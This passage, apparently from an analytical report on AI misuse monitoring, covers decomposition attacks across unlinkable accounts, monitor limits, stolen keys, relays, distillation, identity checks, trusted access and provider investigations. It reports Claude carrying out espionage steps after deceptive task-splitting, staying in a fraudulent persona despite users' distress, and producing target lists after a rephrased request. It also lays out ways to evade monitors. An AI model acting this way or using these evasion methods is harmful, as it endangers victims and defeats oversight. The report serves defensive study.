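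Coalitions and linkable groups can differ. If one person uses four accounts that cannot be connected, that single coalition is split across four linkable groups. A reseller relay with a dozen unrelated customers has the opposite effect, because it puts a dozen separate coalitions into one linkable group.

### The two-worlds argument

Suppose a harmful task needs pieces A, B and C, and a provider receives a request for each from three accounts with no visible link. The accounts could belong to three strangers with ordinary projects, or to one person who combines the answers. The provider receives the same requests in the same order from the same-looking accounts in both cases, which differ only in what happens after the answers leave its systems.

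A monitor decides whether to allow or block a request by applying a rule to what it has seen so far. When the request for A arrives, the monitor has seen the same things in both worlds, so it makes the same decision. The history is therefore still the same when B and then C arrive, and those decisions are the same too. If the rule involves chance, each sequence of decisions has the same probability in both worlds. If the monitor allows all three requests, the attacker in the second world gets the whole task done. If it blocks one, it stops the attacker in the second world but refuses a stranger's ordinary request in the first.

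A more capable monitor would face the same problem. The proof assumes a monitor that has unlimited computing power and knows exactly which piece each request provides. It also covers anything the provider can compute from the traffic, including summaries, suspicion scores, draft answers and the model's internal activity, because all of these would be the same in both worlds.

Blocking can still be worthwhile if few harmless people want one of the pieces. Suppose that for every attacker who asks for the task's rarest piece, ten harmless users ask for it too, and nothing distinguishes the eleven requests. Blocking all eleven stops the attack and refuses ten harmless users. Doing this only 30% of the time stops 30% of attacks and refuses three harmless users on average. For a single task and an attacker who gets one try at each piece, the best possible result is

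attack success rate = 1 − *B*/*D*

where *D* is the number of harmless requests for the rarest piece and *B* is the average number of them that the monitor blocks. An unusual component is therefore cheap to block, while a login page, which thousands of web developers ask for, is very expensive.

### Four pieces and a 1% limit

Suppose a provider is willing to refuse 1% of the harmless requests for the pieces of some task. If it can't tell the attacker's requests from the harmless ones, it blocks 1% of the attacker's requests too. If the task needs four pieces and the monitor blocks each one independently, the attacker gets all four with probability

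0.99⁴ ≈ 96%

If the attacker can try each blocked piece once more, the probability rises to (1 − 0.01²)⁴, or 99.96%.

A much stricter monitor, which blocks half of all requests for these pieces, would let only 0.5⁴, or about 6%, of attacks succeed with one try per piece. With five tries per piece, (1 − 0.5⁵)⁴, or 88%, would succeed. Harmless users can also try again, and after five tries only about 3% of them would still have no answer.

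How much retries hurt the defender therefore depends on how one measures the burden on harmless users. Sun and colleagues show that if the provider limits the share of requests it refuses, attackers who can keep retrying eventually succeed almost every time. If it limits the share of harmless users who never get an answer, retries leave the trade-off unchanged. The paper's most pessimistic conclusions rest on the first measure, which is reasonable because repeated refusals annoy people even when they eventually get an answer.

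### The benchmark

The researchers tested the argument on the same 91 programming tasks and 11,393 matching harmless requests that they used to test TwinGate. They kept a task only if two commercial models refused it as a whole, a smaller model with its refusals removed could not do it alone, and the pieces worked when combined. The tasks required 365 pieces in total.

They compared ten policies: no monitor, eight monitors that a provider could run, and one monitor with an exact list of which piece each request provides. None reliably stopped attacks while keeping wrongly blocked requests within the limits of the TwinGate test.

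The monitors were often good at recognising what a user was asking for. Five of the eight realistic monitors ranked a request for one of the pieces above an unrelated request at least 96.9% of the time. But all eight did little better than guessing at telling an attacker's request from a harmless request for the same piece. Once the researchers removed a telltale opening from the harmless requests, the monitors ranked the attacker's request as more suspicious between 49% and 54% of the time.

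This result is convincing for tasks whose pieces many people want, but the benchmark doesn't measure how common such tasks are. Language models wrote the harmless requests to match the attacks, and the main test left out any task with a piece that had fewer than ten matching requests. The researchers also rotated which of the matching requests counted as the attacker's, so that no monitor could succeed by recognising a writing style. A provider would need its own logs to find out how many of its customers ask for each piece.

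The benchmark also shows that a provider can refuse far fewer requests if it can recognise harmless users. When the attacker had only one try, a provider with perfect knowledge of the pieces had to refuse 17.5% of the matching requests to stop every attack if harmless users also came from new, unrecognisable accounts. That share fell to about 0.8% if harmless users came from stable groups that the provider could recognise, because it could then block mainly newcomers. This advantage shrinks once the attacker can retry.

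### Evidence from outside the traffic

The proof assumes that the provider has only the requests and the account data attached to them. It no longer applies if the provider gets independent evidence of who receives the answers. For example, an identity document might tie two accounts to one person, or a victim might hand over a phishing page that contains code from three accounts. Sun and colleagues also list defences that limit what an attacker can do with the answers, such as running code only in a restricted environment, and measures that make new identities or repeated attempts expensive.

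Agents probably leave more of this evidence than chatbots do. Someone who asks a chatbot for a login page can copy the code and leave. An agent that also puts the page online has to connect to a particular server. If another account's agent sends emails that link to the same server, the provider has evidence that the two accounts are related. An attacker can avoid this by doing the last steps by hand, but then loses some of the convenience of using an agent.

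### Stolen keys

Real attackers also hide behind other people's accounts. Software normally uses a model through an API key, a secret string that identifies the paying customer. Anthropic's September report describes criminals who collect exposed keys and sell them or use them in their own attacks. A stolen key gives its new user free computing power and makes that user's activity look like the owner's.

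A French-speaking hacktivist used only stolen keys in a month-long campaign against European political parties, media and think tanks, and broke into at least 14 of 42 targets. The hacktivist's software switched between keys, so each owner's normal traffic helped conceal the attack. In another case, affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

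In cases like these, a ban would also cut off the victim of the theft. But the key's owner can provide a kind of evidence that the two-worlds argument leaves out. If the owner says that nobody in the company sent certain requests, the provider knows that someone else did, however ordinary the requests look.

### Relays and a platform that came back

Anthropic found one reseller platform that served dozens of life scientists, many of them virologists, in countries where it does not offer Claude. The platform routed their traffic through American servers and used a service with zero data retention, which hid the content. Anthropic discovered the platform after a classifier blocked a grant application for research that would make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade the immune system. The company says the people in its biology cases are working scientists and does not claim they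 intended harm.

In May 2026, Anthropic banned all the accounts it had connected to the platform and worked with partners to take down the relay networks. The operator had to spend some time and effort getting around the ban, but it regained access within days. Within weeks, its developers were using consumer subscriptions under new identities, while the scientists still reached Claude through partners with zero data retention. The developers also changed the platform to send biology requests to other companies' more permissive models.

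Some people don't know they are using a relay. Anthropic says the Chinese company Moonshot secretly forwarded some of its customers' requests to Claude and showed the customers Claude's answers as if they came from its own Kimi models. One customer, probably connected to the Chinese army, was using what looked like Kimi to analyse surveillance footage of a particular person. Closing the account that carried this request would not have stopped the customer or Moonshot, which had thousands of other accounts.

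### Distillation through thousands of accounts

After its February accusations against three companies, Anthropic reported further distillation campaigns by seven Chinese companies. It attributes more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba alone. The table compares how heavily four campaigns used each account. The values in the last column are approximate because they come from dividing Anthropic's rounded figures.

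| Company | Period | Accounts | Exchanges | Exchanges per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Busiest day | 3,500 | 3 million | 860 |
| Zhipu | 10 days | 273 | 771,000 | 280 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days | 1,500 | 400,000 | 13 |
| Moonshot | 10 days | 5,380 | 300,000 | 6 |

A limit of 100 exchanges a day would have affected Alibaba's and Zhipu's accounts but probably few of Moonshot's, which on average were less active than an ordinary programmer's. It would also affect many honest customers who run agents.

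Anthropic nevertheless attributes these campaigns to particular companies with high confidence. Distillation needs a huge number of answers and often repeats the same instructions. Alibaba, for example, added a fixed prompt to each request to make Claude write out its reasoning. These patterns make distillation easier to recognise than a small decomposition attack, in which an attacker who needs only four answers doesn't have to repeat anything.

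### Shared payment and network signals

Anthropic looks for irregular patterns in metadata (information about an account and its connections, not the content of its requests) to find accounts that belong together. It tries to trace these accounts to one organisation so that it can act against all of them at once. Anthropic identified one relay because its operators logged in through proxies (servers that hide a user's internet address) that a banned group of accounts had also used.

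The organisers of large campaigns know about these signals. Alibaba's first group of nearly 5,000 accounts used disposable email addresses, virtual payment cards and proxies that made the traffic appear to come from ordinary homes. When Anthropic banned them, the traffic quickly moved to a second group.

Okta, a company that sells login and identity software, warns that blocking home internet addresses of this kind is risky because they usually have little or no history of abuse. Some operators are much less careful. Okta traced 105,000 automated attempts to sign up for an AI video service to only 251 addresses, more than 400 per address.

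Even a correct link may show only that two accounts have the same supplier. Some of the accounts that Alibaba used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Shared proxies are therefore weak evidence that the people behind two requests are working together, though they are good evidence of a relay, which the provider may forbid anyway.

### Raising the cost of new accounts

New accounts that come with free credit can be worth more than they cost to open. Okta investigated a reseller called Poison Claude, which pooled accounts that had received introductory credit, such as the $100 that Amazon offered new cloud customers. It charged 5% to 15% of the official price for each token and had 881 users, according to a status page its operators had left exposed. Removing the free credit, or releasing it only after a customer has paid some bills, would directly hurt this kind of business.

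Okta also recommends requiring a passkey, a login credential tied to a device, for every new account. It has not yet seen passkeys used in any of the sign-up fraud it tracks. That is encouraging, but Okta sells passkey systems, and fraudsters have had little reason to use passkeys while most services don't require them.

Raising the price of accounts affects some attackers much more than others. If each new account cost $20 in fees and effort, a campaign with 5,000 accounts would cost $100,000 to set up, while a task split over four accounts would cost $80. Spending $100,000 could ruin a small reseller, though a large AI company might pay it without hesitation. Spending $80 would hardly deter anyone planning a serious crime. But if cheap resellers disappeared, people who now buy access from them would have to create accounts themselves, which takes more effort and leaves more traces.

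### Identity checks

An identity check is meant to link each account to a real person. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, users may have to show a physical government photo ID and take a live selfie. Anthropic can require this when it sees signs of unauthorised resale or use from an unsupported country, and it bans accounts that fail the check. An outside company, Persona, holds the images, but TechRadar's *Claude wants your passport as identity verification to access certain capabilities* reports that some users worry about what will happen to their data.

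The checks also exclude honest people. Anthropic accepts documents from most countries, but it refuses digital IDs and temporary paper IDs. Forrester's *OpenAI Requires Identity Verification For Access To Its Latest Models* predicted that OpenAI's checks on organisations would accept documents only from permitted countries. If a provider with 10 million honest customers required a check from everyone, and 2% of them could not or would not complete it, 200,000 people would lose access. Checking only suspicious accounts would exclude fewer honest people, but it would miss harmful accounts that never look suspicious.

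Criminals can get past identity checks too. Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking group that automated the checks on financial exchanges and online marketplaces to stockpile verified accounts. The group also tricked victims into completing genuine checks and then took over their verified sessions. Even when a document shows that a real person passed the check, someone else may use the account afterwards. Still, returning after a ban is much harder for an attacker who needs a new identity each time than for one who needs only a new email address.

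### Redwood Research's early proposal

*Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI*, which the AI safety organisation Redwood Research published when GPT-4 and Claude 2 were current, proposed combining identity checks with monitoring. Developers would remove dangerous biology from the main model and offer it through a separate service, whose customers would show a passport and pay perhaps five times the normal price. Monitors would pick out the most suspicious requests for human experts to read, and anyone caught seeking help with bioterrorism would be permanently banned and referred to the FBI.

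The monitors would not have to be very accurate. Suppose experts can read 0.1% of all requests, and a bioterrorist needs 100 answers. If each dangerous request has a 5% chance of being among those the experts read, the chance of catching the person before the end is

1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99.4%

This calculation holds only if a single detection stops the whole project, which requires the passport check. If the attacker could send each of the 100 requests from a different identity, the experts would catch about five of them, and the attacker would still get answers to the other 95.

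The calculation also assumes that dangerous requests stand out. If they look exactly like other customers' requests, an expert has only the average 0.1% chance of reading each one, and the chance of catching the attacker falls to 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 10%. So even after accounts are linked to people, the monitor still has to recognise the task from one person's combined requests.

### Trusted access in 2026

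Providers first used this approach on a large scale in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) announced a pilot programme in February, alongside the model GPT-5.3-Codex. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*, the programme began with automated identity checks for individuals and a limited partnership arrangement for organisations. OpenAI later added more levels and reserved a specialised model for the highest ones.

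Anthropic started with a small group of organisations that maintain critical software, as Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* describes, and then widened access. Since October 2026, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has had three levels:

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical work | Analysing malware, checking vulnerabilities | Authorised test attacks | Authorised test attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
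| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target review time | Two days | Two weeks | None; the US government takes part |

These programmes help honest experts whose work looks like an attack. An in-house test team that applies for Red Team Access, for example, must confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Once these testers have their own access, the provider can make the filter for the general public stricter without stopping their work.

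Trusted access does much less against decomposition attacks, because customers don't need approval for everyday programming, and a well-made attack consists of requests that look like everyday programming. An attacker can send them from unverified accounts. To prevent this, the provider would have to check the identity of people who want ordinary login pages and email templates, which would exclude many harmless users for a small gain.

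The requirements also favour established organisations. A small testing firm that lacks the standard industry credentials needs a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers and evidence of recent work. An independent researcher can't get the two higher levels, however skilled or trustworthy. Red Team reviews currently take longer than two weeks because of high demand.

Access is narrower still in biology. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is open only to select institutions that already have a service agreement with the company, and OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for some researchers with beneficial projects. Under Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists*, biologists and chemists can use only Opus models for now, because the more capable Fable models block professional biology. Anthropic's threat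 investigators nevertheless conclude that trusted access is the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological capabilities, since a classifier can't reliably identify a scientist's intent.

Approved accounts are also more valuable to steal. Anthropic reports that some groups have tried to reach restricted models through trusted access programmes, and that one group tried more than a dozen routes to an unreleased Claude model without success. Providers have responded with stricter security rules. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that individual members who have not used hardware-backed passkeys since September 2026 return to standard access.

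Anthropic requires members to replace API keys at least every seven days, and from 15 December it will no longer allow long-lived keys for Defense Access. A key that expires within a week is less useful to a thief than the one ShinyHunters affiliates used for three weeks, although a thief who still has access to the customer's systems could steal the next key too.

Approved customers could also resell their access. Anthropic therefore requires separate approval for any service that a member offers to clients, and does not yet accept products that let clients prompt the model themselves. It also requires most members to let it store their data. OpenAI may limit use of its more permissive models under zero data retention, especially on other companies' platforms, where it knows less about the user.

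### Leaving for models that no provider monitors

People who fail a check or lose an account can switch to a model they download and run themselves. Redwood Research acknowledged that its plan would not help at all against misuse of such models. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) that downloadable models lagged the best closed ones by six to seven months in cybersecurity. If that gap holds, denying a hacker the newest closed model delays their access to similar capabilities by about half a year. Defenders can use that time to find and fix weaknesses, but only if they have access to the newer model.

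Some of the people Anthropic banned already had alternatives to Claude. A Chinese researcher who was building software to plan attacks on air defences also ran a separate model on an internal network. The group in Yemen had built an offline toolkit for simulating its rockets that worked without Claude. The provider can no longer monitor such people after they leave, which may be a reason to watch an account for a while before closing it. Strict checks can also drive honest researchers to downloadable models, which raises the share of attackers among the provider's remaining security customers.

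Distillation could narrow the gap between unmonitored models and leading ones. In Anthropic's research, models trained on a leading model's answers could become more capable in biology and hacking even when the answers contained little about either subject, while the original model's safeguards did not carry over. Catching the accounts that collect these answers may therefore also delay the release of unmonitored models that are as useful to an attacker as the leading ones.

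## How AI companies investigate suspicious accounts

Companies usually need human investigators to link accounts to one person or operation. In the cases they publish, something draws attention to an account, a program summarises its activity, and an investigator reads the relevant parts. The team then looks for related accounts, bans them together and shares its findings with other companies.

Many cases start with an automated flag, which can be useful even when the safeguard has already blocked the request. Anthropic's classifier had blocked every request connected with the chikungunya grant application, but investigators kept looking because a military institute was to carry out the research. That led them to the reseller platform. Other cases start with a tip or with a search that doesn't depend on a flag. Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity associated with institutions of hostile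 states and found about 35 research projects. Most were ordinary civilian science, so a user's employer alone is weak evidence of misuse.

### Summaries of summaries

An investigator cannot read weeks of agent sessions for every flagged account. In February 2025, Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, described how Anthropic shortens them:

1. A language model reads one interaction, meaning a prompt and the reply to it. With screenshots, this can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens. The model writes a summary of a few hundred tokens that covers what the user seems to want and what happened in the real world as a result.
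2. A model then reads hundreds of these summaries together, usually all from one user. It writes a report on the overall pattern, with possible harms and references to typical interactions.
3. The model also assigns a level of harm, which helps decide whether a person looks at the report.
4. If the reviewer agrees that the report suggests a violation, he or she opens the interactions it refers to, along with a random sample of others.

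The random sample matters because the model chose the references itself, and they may not be typical of the account.

The method suits long agent sessions because a model reads each interaction in full only once. For example, an account with 300 interactions of 100,000 tokens each contains 30 million tokens, far more than a model can read at once. At 300 tokens per summary, the summaries total only 90,000 tokens. The second model can then detect patterns across interactions that no single interaction would reveal. Sumers and colleagues give the example of a user who asks Claude to click a button on a website. Judging from that request alone, the user could be testing the site or running a click farm, which cheats advertisers with fake clicks.

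A summary can also expose harms that nobody thought to list. The model is instructed to flag anything openly harmful, and it flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives even though these were not on the list of harms.

Anthropic's staff tested the summaries by comparing them with the original interactions. They judged 96% accurate enough for deciding whether the use was harmful, and 98% complete enough. In an account with 300 interactions, a 4% failure rate would produce 12 misleading summaries on average. A misleading summary hardly matters for a click farm, where hundreds of interactions look alike, but it could matter a great deal for a decomposition attack with only seven pieces. The summaries may also leave out a detail, such as a server name, that would have connected two interactions.

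Sumers and colleagues also measured the precision and recall of the account-level flags, but they do not report the figures. *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents* (2025) offers some outside evidence. Its monitors were usually 65% to 85% accurate on computer tasks and did better on ordinary harmful prompts. Hierarchical summarization helped both Claude models tested as monitors, and helped the newer one more. The researchers who ran these tests still considered monitoring too unreliable to be the only safeguard.

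### From one account to an operation

Once investigators understand what an account is doing, they look for others doing the same thing. One person in Bangladesh used 29 Claude accounts to invent political news. According to Anthropic, the person's software always requested 15 headlines, three detailed stories and 15 descriptions of images. Investigators can use a format like that to link accounts even if their names and email addresses differ.

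Evidence on the open internet can show how large an operation is. A French advertising agency used a single account to write for about 70 fake local news sites, which looked independent but used the same hosting. Anthropic noticed the coordination when several sites published almost identical articles about Congo and Rwanda within three minutes.

Some users tell the model who they are. Staff of three Iranian propaganda institutions hid their location when they connected but repeatedly named their employers and roles in conversation. Their documents also had the institutions' names in the footer. Anthropic checked these details against public sources.

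Such evidence often identifies a type of organisation more reliably than a particular one. Anthropic concluded that one account had been recruiting informants among people close to Uyghur fighters in Syria, and that its owner served Chinese interests. The company had only low confidence that the owner was a contractor for Chinese state security. A provider can ban the account without knowing who the owner works for, but a government that wants to respond might need to know.

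After a ban, the company adds the operation's patterns of use to its automated detection and shares indicators, such as website names and internet addresses, with other companies. A ban achieves less when the user already has working software. A consultant in Mali used Claude to write software that monitors about 25 million SIM cards for the state intelligence service. The finished system runs on the service's own computers with its own language models, so banning the consultant ended Claude's help with the software, but the surveillance could continue.

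### The espionage campaign of 2025

The best-known investigation began in mid-September 2025, when Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in Claude Code, its programming agent. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the activity with high confidence to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group tried to break into about thirty organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and succeeded in a few cases.

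The hackers chose the targets and built software that directed Claude through each attack. To get around Claude's training, they divided the work into small, innocent-looking tasks without revealing what the tasks were for. They also told Claude it worked for a legitimate security company and was helping with defensive tests. Claude examined the targets' systems, wrote code to exploit weaknesses, collected passwords and sorted stolen data by its value to intelligence services. The hackers stepped in for perhaps four to six important decisions per campaign.

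*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* reports that Anthropic found the misuse later by combining evidence from separate sessions. The investigators took ten days to establish the full extent of the operation, using Claude to analyse the large amount of data. They banned accounts as they found them, told the affected organisations and worked with the authorities.

Some of the clearest evidence probably appeared too late to prevent the harm. At the end of an attack, the hackers had Claude write full documentation, including files of stolen passwords and descriptions of the systems it had analysed. A monitor could hardly mistake a file of stolen passwords for routine work, but the agent already has the passwords by the time it writes the file.

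The agent also worked much faster than the investigation. At its busiest, it made thousands of requests, often several per second. An online monitor might stop an attack in progress, but an investigation that takes days can only limit a campaign.

Some security researchers outside Anthropic doubted that the attack was as autonomous as the company claimed, and objected that Anthropic had released no technical traces for others to check. In its announcement, Anthropic said Claude did 80% to 90% of the work but didn't explain how it measured this. The company corrected the announcement a day later because the first version wrongly gave the attack's speed as thousands of requests per second. Anthropic itself reported that Claude sometimes invented passwords or presented public information as secret.

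These are good reasons to treat the 80% to 90% figure as a rough estimate, but they cast little doubt on the basic finding that hackers used an agent for most steps of a real attack, especially because Anthropic has since reported several similar operations. Its September 2026 report lists internet addresses and website names for many cases, which other companies can compare with their own records.

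### What 832 banned accounts had in common

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. The researchers chose only the banned accounts with enough detail to match the activity to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques. They worked from a summary of each account and recorded 13,873 actions.

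Guru and colleagues then gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding three factors: the user's threat profile, the model's contribution to the harm, and the actual or potential impact. They added the factors because they wanted to know which cases deserve attention. Security teams often multiply such factors to estimate whether an attack will succeed, which makes the result zero if any factor is zero.

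Suppose each of the three signals is scored from 0 to 1 and counts equally, though Anthropic's weights may differ. A user has clear criminal intent, so their threat profile scores 0.9. They built working malware with Claude, so the model's contribution scores 0.8. Investigators know of no victim, so the impact scores 0.

- Multiplying gives 0.9 × 0.8 × 0 = 0.
- Adding and rescaling gives (0.9 + 0.8 + 0)/3 × 100 ≈ 57.

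The second result keeps the case visible before anyone uses the malware, but adding also gives a high score to someone with no bad intent. Guru and colleagues mention an inexperienced user who accidentally creates a dangerous program while experimenting with a coding agent. A provider would want to know about this but should not treat the user like a criminal. An additive score is therefore better for deciding which accounts to examine than for deciding which to ban.

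The median account used Claude for 16 techniques in each half of the year. Guru and colleagues write that five years ago, using so many techniques might have suggested a well-funded and experienced group. The number of techniques now varies little with skill. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) reports an average of about 16 for the least skilled users and about 20 for the most skilled.

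Neither technical skill nor the number of techniques predicted the risk score well. On a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one, skill had a correlation of 0.28 with the score, after the researchers removed skill from the score to avoid comparing it with itself. The correlation for the number of techniques was 0.27. Squaring these correlations gives the share of the variation in the score that each factor accounts for, which is only 7% to 8%.

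The stage of the attack was more informative. About two-thirds of the accounts used Claude to write malware, which is preparation. Only 54 used it for lateral movement, which means moving between computers inside a network the attacker has already entered. Those 54 had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. The scoring method may partly explain this difference, since impact raises the score and someone moving through a victim's network has already had an impact.

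Guru and colleagues expect orchestration to become the best sign of danger. In orchestration, the attacker builds software that has the model carry out many stages of an attack in sequence and make decisions along the way. Their main example is the 2025 espionage group, which received the maximum score of 100. The group used 30 techniques, but dozens of medium-risk accounts used at least as many, and several low-risk accounts used more. The group stood out because Claude ran the attack by itself, using ordinary security-testing tools.

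This is plausible, but the study does not measure it. The ATT&CK catalogue has no entry for orchestration, so the researchers could not count it across the 832 accounts or calculate a correlation to compare with the 0.28 for skill. The score also rises with the model's contribution, so it is almost certain to be high when the model does nearly everything. A provider could test the idea by measuring how many steps an agent takes between human messages and which tools it uses. It would have to compare the results with those of honest customers, who also run agents for hours without supervision.

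### The problem of studying only caught accounts

All 832 accounts belonged to people whom Anthropic had caught and who had left enough detail to study, so conclusions about them may not hold for attackers in general.

The change over time shows how misleading this can be. The share of accounts with a medium or higher risk score rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. Attackers may have become more dangerous. But suppose that exactly half of all attackers were high-risk throughout the year, and that Anthropic always caught 40% of the low-risk ones. If it caught 20% of the high-risk attackers in the first half, they would make up

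0.5 × 0.2 / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4) ≈ 33%

of the banned accounts. If better detection raised the 20% to 50%, the share would become

0.5 × 0.5 / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4) ≈ 56%

Better detection would then account for the whole increase. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that it may explain part of the rise. They also point out that more accounts were doing work inside victims' networks. But a monitor that had become better at catching high-risk attackers would produce the same shift.

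Selection can also weaken a correlation. Suppose investigators notice an account only if its user is highly skilled or if it does something very harmful. Unskilled users who do little harm never enter the sample. The unskilled users who remain are unusually harmful, so skill seems to matter less than it does.

The same caution applies to the individual case reports, which probably make misuse look clumsier than it is. Many of the people in them named their employer, kept the same format for months or had the model write up their plans. These mistakes make people easier to catch and their cases easier to describe. Companies know much less about users who avoid such mistakes.

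Despite its selection bias, the study is good evidence that people with little skill can use a wide range of techniques with an agent's help, because examples are enough to show this. It is much weaker evidence about how common such people are or whether their number is growing.

### A deception outside the conversation

In some cases of misuse, a monitor can read the entire conversation and find almost nothing suspicious. Anthropic found that a Chinese app studio had used Claude to build more than 20 dating apps and to pose as users on them. The studio advertised the service as fully human. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 invented personas sent about 2.36 million messages to at least 25,000 people.

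Users had to pay to keep chatting. About one profile in four belonged to a real person, and the studio paid these people to make video calls and follow users on social media when a user became doubtful. Another company's model suggested replies for these workers, and a third model made profile pictures. No single AI company had records of the whole operation.

The instructions to Claude read like those for an ordinary role-playing or companion app, and Anthropic says the deception was "not visible from inside any exchange". The instructions told the personas never to admit that they were automated. Someone writing an interactive story might ask for the same thing to keep a character believable, even though it looks damning once one knows about the fraud. The two cases differ in whether the other person knows that the character is artificial, which the conversation may never mention.

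In a small number of the conversations Anthropic sampled, Claude identified the harm in its reasoning. Some users had told a persona Claude was playing about a serious illness or acute distress, but Claude stayed in character.

The evidence of fraud came from the rest of the operation. The studio's technical documents described features that hid parts of the apps, including how users paid, from app-store reviewers. Its advertising promised real people. The advertising and the instructions could each look harmless alone, but an investigator who reads them together can see the deception immediately. The studio had also reached Claude through resellers, which gave Anthropic another reason to close the accounts.

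Monitors that score conversations would probably have missed this case, because there was no harmful request and there were no answers that could be combined into a harmful one. A provider could look for unusual business patterns, such as thousands of romantic personas under one customer, and then check what the customer tells the public. Honest companion apps would also have many personas, so the provider needs to check the public statements to tell the two apart.

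### Evidence from other companies and the public

Several investigations depended on information that the provider could not have found in its own records:

| Outside evidence | Case | What it added |
|---|---|---|
| Tip from the research project All Eyes on Wagner | Russian propaganda on a radio station in the Central African Republic | Led Anthropic to the account and helped confirm who was involved |
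| Tip from OpenAI about a user who had returned after a ban | Fake grassroots posts in Kenya | Led Anthropic to the account |
| Lead from Meta | Pro-Russian articles on African news sites | Led OpenAI to the account |
| Leaked brochure, reported by the journalism network Forbidden Stories | Surveillance of social media users in Iran and the Gulf | Matched the software that the account was building |
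| Public posts identical to ChatGPT's answers | Comments from a Russian content farm | Showed OpenAI where the text had gone |

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) relies heavily on the last kind of evidence. In the content-farm case, a user had ChatGPT write seven posts at once, and investigators found six of them on six different X accounts. One had more than 150,000 views and another had 57. The posts came from the same request, so the difference probably came from the accounts' followers. Investigators could not have told from the conversation alone which posts reached anyone.

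Another case in the February report shows that refusing a request may not stop the user. In October 2025, a user connected with Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi. The model refused. About two weeks later, the same user asked it to improve a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT. Investigators then found one of the campaign's hashtags on several websites, in posts that hardly anyone had seen.

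This is strong evidence because the user's report matches the public posts. OpenAI had weaker evidence in a romance fraud case from Cambodia. The fraudsters' own messages suggested that they dealt with hundreds of targets at a time and took in thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI could not confirm this, and criminals may exaggerate their results to impress a manager.

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), published in June, covers only two groups of accounts. One wrote posts blaming data centres for high electricity prices, and the other criticised American tariffs and technology policy. OpenAI connected the second group with a network on X that falsely claimed ChatGPT users' data had leaked. The network's posts did not appear to come from ChatGPT, so the company relied on how the accounts behaved. Accounts in the second group and the network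 had shared the same stranger's post within a few hours, and the network had repeatedly promoted the second group's posts.

That is reasonable evidence of coordination, though weaker than identical text. OpenAI is also cautious about linking the operation to an older Chinese one, because the two shared only some images. OpenAI has an interest in this subject because it needs new data centres and was itself a target of the false claims. But it acknowledges in the report that there was a legitimate debate about energy prices and that most of the posts got little or no response.

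Google can also draw on evidence from victims, because it owns Mandiant, a company that investigates computer break-ins. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), whose latest edition appeared on 16 November, covers misuse of Gemini and of tools that Google does not make. For the May edition, Google combined Mandiant's cases with its own research and evidence from Gemini. Traces on a victim's computers can reveal an attack that used a downloaded model, even though no provider would have a record of it. These traces may not show which model the attacker used or what the attacker asked it.

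In a post about one of these reports, Google describes the first time it has found an attacker with a zero-day exploit that it believes was developed with the help of AI. A zero-day exploit uses a weakness that the software's maker does not yet know about. The attacker planned to use the exploit widely, and Google thinks its discovery may have prevented this.

The three companies broadly agree that attackers are giving agents more of the work. Google's *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026), a short companion to the November edition, describes a shift to autonomous attacks and also promotes Google's AI security product. The agreement is somewhat persuasive because the companies have different evidence, but all three sell AI for defence and choose which cases to publish.

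### What the reports leave out

Company threat reports are good evidence that a kind of misuse happens, and they often explain in detail how it works, but they are poor evidence of how well monitoring works. Neither Anthropic's September report nor OpenAI's June report gives the share of misuse that the company missed, the number of customers it banned by mistake, or the number of accounts its staff examined and cleared. OpenAI's June report also omits the number of accounts in each group.

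Anthropic describes individual failures. In one case, Claude refused to write a report for Chinese security officials, but after the user rephrased the request, it produced guidance that named ten private citizens as targets for control. In another, Claude helped with surveillance work over many sessions and no safeguard intervened. Other companies can use these examples to look for similar weaknesses, but they can't tell how often such failures occur, because nobody outside Anthropic knows how many similar requests its safeguards stopped.

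A company can estimate how much misuse it misses by, for example, having testers imitate attackers and recording how many of them the investigators catch. This gives a clear result, but only for the kinds of attack the testers think of.

Outside tips offer another way, which biologists use to estimate animal populations. Suppose a provider's monitors find 200 harmful operations in a year. Tips from other companies and journalists point to 50, of which the monitors had already found 20. If the tips are a fair sample, the monitors catch 20 of every 50 operations, or 40%, and the total is about

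200 × 50 / 20 = 500

The two sources together found 230 of these operations, which leaves about 270 that nobody noticed. The true number of unnoticed operations would probably be higher, because an operation careful enough to escape the monitors is also less likely to be noticed by a journalist.

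## Setting thresholds and choosing a response

A provider has to decide how strong its suspicion must be before it acts, and what to do to the account when it does. Both decisions depend on how many of the suspects are innocent, and usually the great majority are.

### The base-rate problem

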